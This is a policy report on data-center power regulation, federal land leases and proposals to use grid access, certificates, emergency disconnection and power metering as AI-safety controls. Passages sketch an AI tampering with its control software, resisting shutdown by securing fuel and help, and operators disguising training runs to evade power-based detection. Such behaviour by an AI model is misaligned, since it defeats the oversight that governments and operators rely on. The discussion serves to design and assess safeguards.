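Local governments have the most discretion. A council asked to rezone farmland for a data center can refuse for almost any reasonable public purpose. If the zoning already allows data centers, officials must usually issue a building permit to anyone whose plans meet the code. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia ended that automatic approval in March 2025, and its elected board now votes on each new project. Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so a developer who builds outside city limits there may face no land-use decision.

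Utilities have much less discretion, because they have a duty to serve customers in their territory. A utility can tell a developer to wait until 2031 for a new substation, or demand a large deposit, but it cannot turn away a data center because it would rather serve a steel mill. Even a shortage of power plants may not justify a refusal. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuses in the region's electricity markets, asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. According to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), FERC unanimously denied the complaint because the monitor had not proved that PJM's rules were unlawful or that PJM was breaking them.

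A developer who generates power on site avoids three of the grid approvals in the table. But if a separate company owns the generators, the project may run into state franchise laws, which protect the local utility's monopoly. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that developers still have to deal with these laws even where FERC has made co-location easier.

The air permit is the main obstacle for a gas-powered site. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year generally needs the strictest kind of federal permit, and the permitting agency has a year to decide once the application is complete. Backup diesel generators usually qualify for a simpler permit because they seldom run. The permit is an obstacle only if the agency enforces the requirement. In Memphis, xAI relied on a local exemption for temporary equipment to run gas turbines for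 about a year before the county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025.

Regulators can also intervene in a data center's gas supply, but only on narrow grounds. FERC approves an interstate pipeline if it finds that the public needs it. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing one project's environmental effects does not have to study those of separate projects upstream or downstream. FERC therefore does not have to consider what happens in the data center that a pipeline supplies.

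### The federal orders of June 2026

FERC has traditionally left large electricity customers to the states, because a factory or data center buys its power at retail. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take a larger role. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule that the commission must consider. His proposal covered customers above 20 MW and supported letting a developer file one joint request for a data center and the power plant that would serve it (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). Many in the industry expected a single national rule.

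FERC announced in April 2026 that it intended to act, and on June 18 it issued six orders, one to each grid operator under its authority. The six regions account for nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. White & Case points out that FERC left Wright's proposal open for regions without such an operator, including most of the Southeast, so it can still make a rule for them.

Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules or explain how it would change them. It also had 30 days to report on how the region would get enough generation. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which is addressed to PJM, the commission found that PJM's rules appeared to be unlawful because they lacked four things:

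- a clear process for applications and studies, with operating requirements for large customers once they connect
- published costs for grid upgrades, and a standard agreement that makes the customer responsible for them
- transmission services for flexible customers, who agree to draw less from the grid at certain times
- terms for power plants that serve a large customer nearby

Wilson and Li add that FERC wants most of the operators to finish studies in 60 to 90 days and to demand larger financial commitments as a project advances. Speculative developers would then have to drop out or risk more money. The standard agreement would set a minimum payment so that other customers would not pay for a new line to a data center that never opened.

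The orders propose to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Co-located data centers come under separate rules. FERC took the definition from the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, which already had a process for such customers. The definition counts a whole site, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one campus among several connections. But two 40 MW sites in different towns would both fall below the threshold, and either could host a training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days on H100s, which needs about 40 MW.

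FERC wanted to connect data centers faster. It agreed with Wright that large customers should be able to connect in a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory manner". The word "non-discriminatory" limits what anyone could do with the new rules. A grid operator may treat a data center differently from a steel mill if their loads affect the grid differently, for example because one load can drop by hundreds of megawatts in a second. But it would have trouble defending a rule based on what the customer's computers were doing.

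*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, which he called "a statement of duty" rather than a threat, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). Wilson and Li think separate orders will also survive legal challenges from the states better than a national rule, because FERC already regulates all six operators.

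On October 9, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to large customers without new generation. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) quotes the commissioners' reasoning that federal law "leaves to the states alone" any retail sale of electricity. Howland reports that they also thought the plan might be discriminatory. PJM, like every grid operator, can still order utilities to cut demand when the grid is about to fail. It had wanted to cut power to data centers before other customers, and FERC's decision leaves that choice largely to state governments.

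All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed (2026) in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. Their plans differ; besides PJM's single one-year review of power plants and large customers, Howland lists proposals on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and publishing costs. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so its first decisions should come in January 2027 or later.

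### How fast a grid operator can cut supply

At about 1:20 a.m. on February 15, 2021, as a winter storm was shutting down power plants across Texas, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW of demand. It then ordered larger cuts, and by about 2 a.m. the total had reached 10,500 MW, equal to the demand of five to seven sites the size of Colossus 2. The grid had been within about five minutes of a collapse that could have blacked out most of the state for weeks.

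Engineers can therefore switch off several gigawatts in less than an hour, but choosing what to switch off was harder. The utilities cut whole neighborhood circuits and planned to rotate the outages, but supplies were so short that many homes had no power for days, and more than 200 people died in the storm. Some of the circuits also powered equipment that delivered gas to power plants, so cutting them made the shortage worse. A large data center is easier to switch off separately, because it usually has its own substation, which few other customers depend on.

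Texas gave its grid operator more control over such customers in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law applies to new customers that want at least 75 MW at one site, and the state's utility commission can lower the threshold. Applicants pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and must show that they control the land. They also have to disclose two things:

- *Duplicate requests.* The customer must tell the utility if it is seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in Texas, which should remove some of the double counting from the state's queue.
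- *Backup generators.* The customer must describe any on-site backup that could carry at least half its demand.

Under the emergency rules, large customers that connect after December 31, 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT orders outages. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell those with enough backup to run their generators or use less power. Critical gas facilities are exempt, which avoids repeating the 2021 mistake of cutting their power. Under a separate section, the utility commission must review plans to put a new large customer beside an existing power plant, and it can refuse them or attach conditions if the arrangement would leave the grid short of power.

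Senate Bill 6 is probably the strongest American law for interrupting a data center's supply. But a cut under it may not interrupt any computing, as with curtailment in PJM, because the data center may switch to backup generators. Federal rules set no limit on how long emergency generators can run in a real emergency. During a storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used its emergency powers to let ERCOT and PJM call on backup generators at data centers.

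The disclosure rules have a similar limit. Texas utilities will learn how many megawatts a site requests and how much backup it has, but the law does not require the owner to name the AI developer that will rent the chips or to say what the chips will compute.

### Places that already ration electricity

Some governments outside the United States decide more openly which data centers get power.

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and for several years the grid operator made almost no new connection offers around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that informal freeze with a policy. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and sell into the national market. Within six years, it must also obtain 80% of its annual electricity from additional renewable projects in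 Ireland. The generators can supply other users when the grid is short of power, but they also mean that a government could not later shut the site down by disconnecting it from the grid.

Singapore's government paused new data centers in 2019 because they were using a growing share of the small country's land and electricity. It then ran a trial competition and awarded about 80 MW to four operators in 2023. A second round, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 MW. Applicants must meet strict efficiency standards, get at least half their power from approved green sources and show what their project would do for the economy. Officials can therefore turn down a sound project because another is better, which an American utility generally cannot do. But 200 MW would supply only about an eighth of Colossus 2, one of the largest AI sites.

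Québec has cheap hydroelectric power, and cryptocurrency miners rushed there in 2018. The state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, now has a separate customer class for blockchain computing. It can make these customers cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. This helps the system through cold winter mornings, when electric heating raises demand. The cuts could take about 3% of a mine's energy over a year. If the same terms applied to the 1 GW AI site in Epoch AI's cost model, the idle time would waste about $260 million a year in spending on computers and other fixed costs, a bit less than half the site's electricity bill.

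Hydro-Québec's blockchain class is the clearest precedent for supplying electricity on terms that depend on what a customer computes. It works partly because most miners use chips that can only mine cryptocurrency, so an inspector can recognize a mine by its equipment. It is harder for an inspector to tell what AI chips are used for, since the same ones can train a model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather.

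In 2023, Québec ended Hydro-Québec's automatic duty to serve new projects of 5 MW or more. The energy minister now chooses which of them get power, considering the grid's capacity and the projects' economic, social and environmental effects. Without a similar change, utilities' duty to serve would continue to limit an American state's ability to choose among data centers.

### Moratoria and local opposition

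New York has the only statewide moratorium known to be in force. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing new data centers above 50 MW for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Existing data centers can keep running. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state at the time. *New York Becomes First State to Ban New Data Centers* (Park, 2026) describes the order as halting new environmental permits. If so, a developer could not avoid it by generating its own power, because the generators would need permits too.

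Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium when Hochul decided to act alone. That bill would generally apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). It would also create a separate class of utility service for large data centers and set renewable energy goals. In early November, the campaign group NY Renews was still urging her in *Gov Hochul* (2026) to sign the bill before the end of the year.

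Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data centers. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on sites above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centers. By July, bills to restrict new data centers had appeared in 14 state legislatures, but Data Center Watch reports that most of the limits in force were local. For example, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and Larimer County, Colorado, has a temporary moratorium.

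Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills in March 2026 to impose a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. Neither chamber has passed them, and they will expire with this Congress in early January 2027. The sponsors are unusual in citing the dangers of AI itself, alongside jobs and electricity bills.

State and local officials have mostly given other reasons. Hochul's order is meant to protect New York's environment and electricity system, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), and she has promoted AI in the state's own agencies. Residents who fight a project tend to cite noise, water, farmland and their electricity bills. Many may also distrust AI, but a council that expects to be sued for refusing a rezoning has to give reasons related to land use.

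Elections add to the pressure. Data Center Watch notes that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for a data center, whether or not voters had it in mind. A politician who believes such support loses elections has a reason to delay the next project, but could approve it once the developer offers enough tax revenue or a quieter cooling system, neither of which makes the AI safer.

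### Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills. Suppose a utility's power lines cost $1 billion a year and its customers use 20 TWh, so the lines cost them 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses another 4 TWh. If it needs upgrades that cost $100 million a year, the $1.1 billion total is spread over 24 TWh, and everyone pays less, at 4.6 cents. If the upgrades cost $400 million a year, the figure rises to 5.8 cents.

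Until recently, growth in electricity use seems to have held prices down more often than it raised them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average prices tended to rise less where electricity use grew more, because the growth spread fixed costs over more sales. This is a correlation, and low prices may have attracted large customers.

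Inflated forecasts of data center demand can raise household bills before the data centers start running. In PJM's capacity auctions, utilities pay power plants to be available at peak demand. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to about $270 for the next. If the utility passes on the full increase, a household responsible for 2.5 kW of the peak would pay $246 a year instead of $26, or about $18 more a month. The market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total to data centers, including some not yet built.

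The two findings are compatible. The Berkeley study ended in 2024, when many regions still had spare capacity, and the higher auction prices reached customers in June 2025. PJM now expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, so the earlier pattern is unlikely to continue there. Capacity is also only one part of a bill, and storm damage, wildfire prevention, fuel prices and replacing old lines have raised prices in states with few data centers.

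Regulators can shift more costs to large customers. The agreements that FERC wants would make these customers cover more of their own grid upgrades, and several states now require data centers to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not they use it. Neither measure lowers the auction price, which rises for everyone when demand grows faster than the supply of power plants. A state that made data centers pay for their own lines would still have a reason to limit the number of data centers until developers built more power plants.

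## Attaching AI safety conditions to land and power

A utility cannot lawfully refuse to serve a data center because its AI might be dangerous. A landlord has more freedom, and the federal government owns a lot of land. In January 2025, President Biden tried to use that land to get AI companies to accept requirements for security and model evaluation.

### Biden's order on federal sites

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier" AI data centers and clean power plants. A data center counted as frontier, whatever its capacity in megawatts, if a company could use it to train, within a reasonable time,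 a model that roughly matched the best models of the time.

Companies would get land, faster federal permits and help finding spare grid capacity. They would pay all the costs and match their electricity use with new clean power, hour by hour. The departments were also to write these duties into the leases:

- *Security.* Companies had to follow government standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which covered the trained models as well as the buildings. The Defense Department was to add regulations with penalties within a year.
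- *Model evaluation.* Data center owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI models. It would help the institute study any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, and look for "national-security or other significant risks".
- *Investors.* Companies had to report who was financing the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds.
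- *Government use.* Companies had to join regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer the government access on terms no worse than market rates.

The evaluation duty applied even to models that a company trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land. But the order did not say what would happen if a model did badly. The institute would get cooperation but no power to stop a training run or a release. The departments could also leave out a term they thought conflicted with national defense or the public interest.

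The departments were supposed to invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and choose winners by the end of June. By then President Trump was in office, and his administration kept the plan to use federal land. In April the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* set a goal of starting construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost exactly Biden's dates. The request named 16 possible sites, and the law firm Perkins Coie called it largely consistent with Biden's order. But the department cited an order that Trump had signed on January 23, and Utility Dive noted that the request did not specify clean energy.

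The department opened its first site to applications in September, after Trump revoked Biden's order. No company appears to have signed a lease that included the evaluation duty, so there is no evidence of how the duty would have worked in practice.

### What federal sites require now

Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, revoked Biden's order. The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land and adds possible loans, grants and tax incentives. It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new supply for AI work. A government can therefore write a rule based on both power demand and type of computing, but this rule determines who gets help and does not require anyone to allow model evaluations.

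The next day, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites, including Idaho National Laboratory. By October the department had invited proposals for Idaho, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

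Idaho offers about 44,000 acres. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) says officials will judge applications on the readiness of the technology, the applicant's finances and its permitting plans. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes leases that allow at least ten years of operation. The companies would pay for everything, and new nuclear power would count in an applicant's favor. The department's stated aims include "secure" infrastructure, so the final leases may well contain security terms, but its announced criteria do not include willingness to have models evaluated.

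In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The plan combines a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear.

In November 2026, the Army invited proposals for nine bases. It will consider power plants alone or power plants with data centers, but not data centers alone. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that leases will last 25 years and that, if the grid fails, each site must be able to restore power within an hour and keep it on for at least 14 days. Developers will also handle security, according to EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026). In March, the Army picked Carlyle and CyrusOne to negotiate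 for two other bases, but neither had a final lease by late November.

The 14-day rule makes sense for a military base, but it also means that cutting the grid supply would not stop the computing for at least two weeks. The government would have to rely instead on its rights as landlord, which could be strong because a lease can allow inspections and require a shutdown on request, wherever the electricity comes from. A signed lease is also harder to undo than an executive order. If companies had signed leases under Biden's order, revoking the order would not by itself have cancelled the terms of those leases.

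Attaching safety conditions to federal land gives the government limited leverage, because developers who dislike the conditions can buy private land instead, such as a farm in Texas. Federal sites are a small part of the market.

### Six ways to use electricity supply

Conditions on electricity could also apply to data centers on private land. Horn, an electricity specialist interested in AI safety, argues in a short online post that the grid offers quick wins because governments already regulate it heavily and can disconnect customers. He puts electricity at about 25% of a data center's cost, much higher than the 7% in Epoch AI's model, but his argument depends more on regulation than on price.

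A supporter of the idea posted a longer proposal online in 2026. It describes a series of measures but leaves many details open. The table gives one workable version.

| Measure | Trigger | Responsible body | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A large connection request | AI authority, with the utility passing on the request | The owner doesn't yet know its customers, or calls AI "cloud computing" |
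| Checking | A completed disclosure form | AI authority or approved auditors | Auditors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips compute |
| Conditional access | A decision on whether, when and how much to connect | Utility, acting on the authority's certificate | The developer moves or generates its own power |
| Continuing duties | New chips, new major customers, or a yearly renewal | AI authority | The use changes while the megawatts stay the same |
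| Emergency interruption | A finding that the site is enabling serious harm | AI or security agency decides, utility disconnects | Backup power keeps the chips running, or the cut harms other users |
| Rules for private generation | A plan for a large on-site plant | Agency that permits the plant or the data center | No utility is involved, and small generators are easy to add |

Governments already use parts of this approach for other purposes. Hydro-Québec asks applicants whether they will use electricity for blockchain computing, and can change a customer's connection charges if it discovers within five years that the answer was wrong. The European Union makes data centers above 500 kW report their energy performance every year. Neither rule requires sites to report which AI models they run.

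The later measures depend on the earlier ones. Officials cannot safely disconnect a building in an emergency if they have never learned what it contains. Rules for private generation are needed because the other measures give developers one more reason to buy gas turbines and avoid the whole process.

The best argument for the scheme is that it would fail for different reasons than other safeguards. A developer can ignore a worrying test result, and a capable AI system might tamper with the software meant to control it, but a person could still open a circuit breaker in either case. A system trying to keep itself running would also have to secure fuel, spare parts and the help of people on site, which would give others more time to notice. The argument holds only while dangerous systems need large, known sites, so it does not apply to a model that someone has already copied to a thousand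 rented servers.

### Trading speed for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to build AI data centers faster, but argues that this is worth little if other countries can steal the models trained there. Training a powerful model takes enormous amounts of money and electricity, but a thief can run a stolen copy fairly cheaply. Many of the defenses against theft have to be built into the data center itself.

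IFP doubts that companies will provide those defenses on their own. Most lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. The public would also bear some of the damage from a theft. Because developers need help with power and permits, a government could offer faster permits to companies that meet a high security standard.

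The trade could be attractive even if the standard is expensive. In Epoch AI's cost model, a month without power costs about $660 million per gigawatt of computers, so saving three months could be worth up to $2 billion per gigawatt.

IFP's trade and the electricity proposal overlap on security but differ on safety. Locks, guards and background checks can stop a foreign government from stealing a model, but they don't address a model that is dangerous even when only its owner controls it. Biden's order asked for both security and evaluation. A government that offered speed in exchange for security alone would speed up the buildout of well-guarded models that no outsider had tested.

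CSIS's *Power Access for AI* proposes a similar bargain for the grid. Data centers would get connected sooner, or get more capacity, if they accepted binding rules for cutting demand at peak hours and in emergencies. Utilities would verify compliance through live measurements. The paper's author, Arushi Sharma Frank, also advises Emerald AI, a company working on flexible data centers, so she has an interest in the idea, but the mechanism is sound. To serve AI safety, the rules would have to require data centers to pause their computers. Sharma Frank says the grid operator need not care whether a site cuts demand this way or by switching to batteries and generators, but switching would leave the computers running in an AI emergency.

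### A worked example: connecting a 300 MW site

Suppose a state law bars utilities from connecting any AI data center above 100 MW that lacks a certificate from an AI authority. A developer applies for 300 MW, enough to run about 141,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at 2.12 kW each. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over eight days, or one of about 1.2 × 10^27 in 100 days. The larger run is close to the rough figure for a leading model of 2026.

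The developer sends the utility an ordinary connection request and sends the authority a form that asks for:

- the owner, and every customer that will use more than a tenth of the chips
- the number and type of chips
- any training run planned above 10^26 operations
- any services on which lives depend, and the circuits that supply them
- the capacity of the batteries and generators, and how many hours the fuel lasts

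A data center's large customers also sign the form, because the owner often doesn't know what they compute. The authority compares the form with chip purchase records and contracts, visits the site, and issues a certificate for one year. The utility receives one page with the site's address, its permitted megawatts, the expiry date and a list of breakers to open if an emergency order arrives. It never sees the customer list and makes no judgment about AI. Utilities already work this way with electrical inspectors, whose approval they commonly need before turning on permanent service. If the authority finishes while the utility is still studying the connection, the certificate causes no delay.

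#### A false declaration

The developer and its main customer state that the site will run only finished models. Three months after it opens, the customer starts an undeclared run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 of the chips. The run takes less than 12 days. The certificate is still valid, and the site draws no more than its 300 MW, so the utility has no reason to act.

The authority might learn about the run from an employee, or from a technical check of the workload if it has one that works, but probably too late. It can hold a hearing, suspend the certificate and have the utility cut the site's power, but the customer already has the model and can move it. Disconnection then harms the building's owner and its honest tenants more than the customer that lied.

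The law would therefore need large fines that apply to customers as well. Suppose an honest answer would have led to a one-month review before opening. A 300 MW site has roughly 250 MW of computers, so an idle month costs up to $165 million. If the authority catches one lie in five, the fine has to exceed $825 million to make lying unprofitable. If the review took three days, the fine would have to exceed about $80 million. Quick reviews reduce the cost of answering honestly, and probably do more for compliance than the threat of a large fine that a court might reduce.

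#### An emergency

A year later, the authority concludes that a model at the site is attacking water utilities' computers. The AI halls use 240 MW, and the other 60 MW runs ordinary cloud services, including patient records for several hospitals. The site has 200 MW of generators and fuel for 48 hours.

If nobody has prepared, the utility opens the main breaker and the batteries carry the load until the generators start. The operator then has to shed 100 MW. Even if it protects the hospital records and makes all the cuts in the AI halls, 140 MW of AI keeps running for two days, or longer if fuel trucks arrive. If the generators fail to start, the AI stops but the hospitals lose their records. The outcome is worst if the operator gives the AI priority over the hospital records.

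The authority could have prevented this by making the certificate depend on separate wiring. The hospital services would have their own circuit, breaker and generators. On the AI circuits, a physical lock would keep the generators from starting while an emergency order was in force. The order would then work as follows:

1. The authority notifies the operator, the utility and the grid operator, which has to prepare for a sudden 240 MW drop in demand.
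2. The operator gets 15 minutes to stop the software and save its logs, which investigators will need.
3. The utility opens the breakers for the AI halls and leaves the hospital circuit on.
4. Staff lock the generators, and an inspector confirms that the chips are off.
5. The order expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.

If the hospitals also use AI in those halls, for example to read scans, separate wiring can't protect them, and they need a second supplier at another site. An operator who refuses to cooperate could bypass the locks, so the authority may have to send people in. The switch would also attract attackers. In 2017 hackers used malware called Triton against the safety system designed to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A switch that needs a person on site is slower than a remote one but harder to hack. Neither kind will stop the attack on the water utilities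 if copies of the model are running elsewhere.

### The main objections

Utilities know nothing about AI, but the certificate means they don't need to. The authority instead has to hire people who can question a leading developer's engineers, and it has to decide quickly enough that a utility isn't holding a finished connection for months. It needs enough funding to do both, because underfunding it would do as much damage as a bad law.

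*Power use does not measure danger.* A 300 MW site might be used to make videos, while a far smaller one is used to train a harmful model. The example uses the 100 MW threshold only to decide who must fill in a form, so including a harmless site by mistake does little damage. Missing a dangerous site is worse, and that will happen more often as chips get more efficient. With Vera Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, a 10 MW site could complete 10^26 operations in about 40 days without filing. Biden's definition, based on what a data center could train, would not have gone out of date in this way, but someone would have had to apply it case by case, which a utility can't do.

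*Disclosure could become surveillance or political control.* A government that knows which customers use which data centers, and can cut their power, could use both against a newspaper or an opposition party. Limiting the form to very large customers, keeping it confidential and requiring a judge's approval would reduce the risk. Biden's order shows the concern is realistic. Besides imposing safety duties, it let the departments limit certain investors' involvement and required companies to offer their models for military and intelligence uses. A future government could keep those terms and drop the evaluations.

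Horn's strategy would make this problem worse. He sees the lack of public attention to electricity rules as an advantage, and suggests that governments could require a "kill switch" on grounds of grid health. Texas has in effect done so for large new customers. But if the law justifies the switch on those grounds, it can lawfully be used only for that purpose, and courts can reject a decision if the stated reason is a pretext. The public is also paying attention now. Cook reports an August 2026 poll in which roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. A power to turn off AI systems is more likely to last, and less likely to be misused, if a legislature has debated it openly.

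*Chips are a better control point.* For most purposes they are:

| | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One company makes most of the advanced AI chips | About 3,000 utilities in the United States alone, plus private generators |
| Can officials tell AI from other uses? | Largely, from the type of chip | No |
| When control applies | Mainly at sale | As long as the site runs |
| Substitutes | Few | Gas, solar panels with batteries, reactors |

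An official who wants to limit how much AI computing exists should start with the few companies that make and sell the chips. Electricity is useful mainly after the chips are sold. Sales records and power records are also more informative together. If sellers report that a company bought 141,000 GB300s and its declared sites have power for only 70,000, the authority knows that the rest are in storage, resold or running at an undeclared site.

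### The laws each measure would need

The government can put most of these measures into leases on federal land without asking Congress. The Army leases land under an existing statute, and a company that breaks the terms is in breach of contract. A later president can drop the terms from new leases, as Trump did with Biden's after about six months.

On private land, nearly everything needs legislation:

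| Measure | Law needed on private land |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | State law, or a federal law to cover every state. Utility commissions can already ask about uses that affect the grid. |
| Checking | A law that gives an AI authority staff, a right to inspect, and a duty to keep what it learns confidential |
| Conditional access | A state exception to the utility's duty to serve, and a federal exception wherever FERC's ban on undue discrimination applies |
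| Continuing duties | Penalties for operators and for their large customers |
| Emergency interruption | A federal law that sets the trigger, the time limit, court review and compensation, and protects utilities that obey from lawsuits |
| Private generation | A law that applies to the data center itself, however it gets its power |

The Energy Department's current emergency powers over electricity cover shortages and threats to the grid. They might apply to an AI system that attacked the grid, but they would not apply to one that attacked hospitals or helped someone make a weapon.

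A legislature willing to pass the law on private generation would be regulating data centers directly, so it would no longer need electricity as its legal basis. It might still want the utility's help with enforcement. A regulator that relies on fines has to find a violation, prove it and defend the case in court while the data center keeps running. If the utility can't connect a site without a certificate, the owner has to go to the regulator before the data center starts running.

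## Using power measurements to detect AI training

In the example of the 300 MW site, the utility could not tell that a customer was secretly training a model, because the site stayed within its permitted power. A faster meter might have revealed the training. Training and inference can use the same total power, but during training, power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

Such a meter helps only at a site that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. At a declared site, inspectors can choose the meter and attach it to the supply cable. A government looking for an undeclared site has to search among millions of electricity customers, mostly with data that utilities already collect.

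### The rhythm of a training run

A training run repeats one short cycle, called a step. Each chip calculates on its own share of the data, then the chips exchange results so that they all update the model in the same way. The chips draw nearly full power while calculating and about 30% less while exchanging results. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

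Groups of servers running inference don't share timing. Each group handles its own stream of users, continually adds new requests and removes finished ones, and doesn't wait for the others. Suppose a site has 100 groups, and each group's power swings by 10 kW. If the groups train one model in step, the site's power swings by 1,000 kW. If they serve users independently, most of the swings cancel out, so the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of groups, to about 100 kW, and has no regular rhythm.

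The training rhythm varies because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step, for anywhere from less than a minute to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such a test detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it typically varied by 0.4 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second).

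### Tracking a rhythm that wanders

Kimpson and colleagues adapted a tracker that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and compare each one with the frame's median.
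3. Choose one frequency in each frame, so that together they form the path with the highest score.
4. Raise an alarm if that score is above a threshold.

The score of a path is

[sum over all frames of ln(strength ÷ median) − total places moved] ÷ 36

where moving one place means switching to the neighboring frequency from one frame to the next. A real rhythm drifts slowly, so its path needs few moves. Random variation may be strongest at 0.5 Hz in one frame and 1.4 Hz in the next, and a path that chased it would lose more in penalties than it gained in strength.

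A steady rhythm four times as strong as the median scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Inference also produces a best path, since some frequency is always the strongest, but in one example the path scored only 0.73. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of five-minute windows would cause a false alarm at a site with no large training run.

### Results in simulation

The tracker detected at least 96% of training runs when operators did not try to hide them. This required a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Utilities' billing meters usually record a total every 15 minutes, so inspectors would need to install their own.

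A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window is too high for a meter that runs all the time. A day has 288 of these windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, which cut the rate to about 0.1% for a whole run.

They also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to disguise their training. Most disguises failed. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. Watching longer would not have caught many more, because nearly all the remaining runs looked too much like ordinary inference for the evidence to build up.

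Disguising a run also made the model learn more slowly. In experiments with a very small language model, runs with the strongest disguises needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality. With that much extra compute, the secret run of just under 12 days at the 300 MW site would have taken 22 to 43 days on the same chips. That could deter a company racing its rivals, but a government that badly wanted a secret model would probably accept the delay. Nobody has measured whether the slowdown is the same for large models.

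### Why a real site may be harder

Kimpson and colleagues simulated training from published descriptions of its power use, without measuring a real facility. They had to build their own model of inference, which they have not compared with measurements. Companies treat facility-scale power data as proprietary, so outsiders have had little data to test simulations against.

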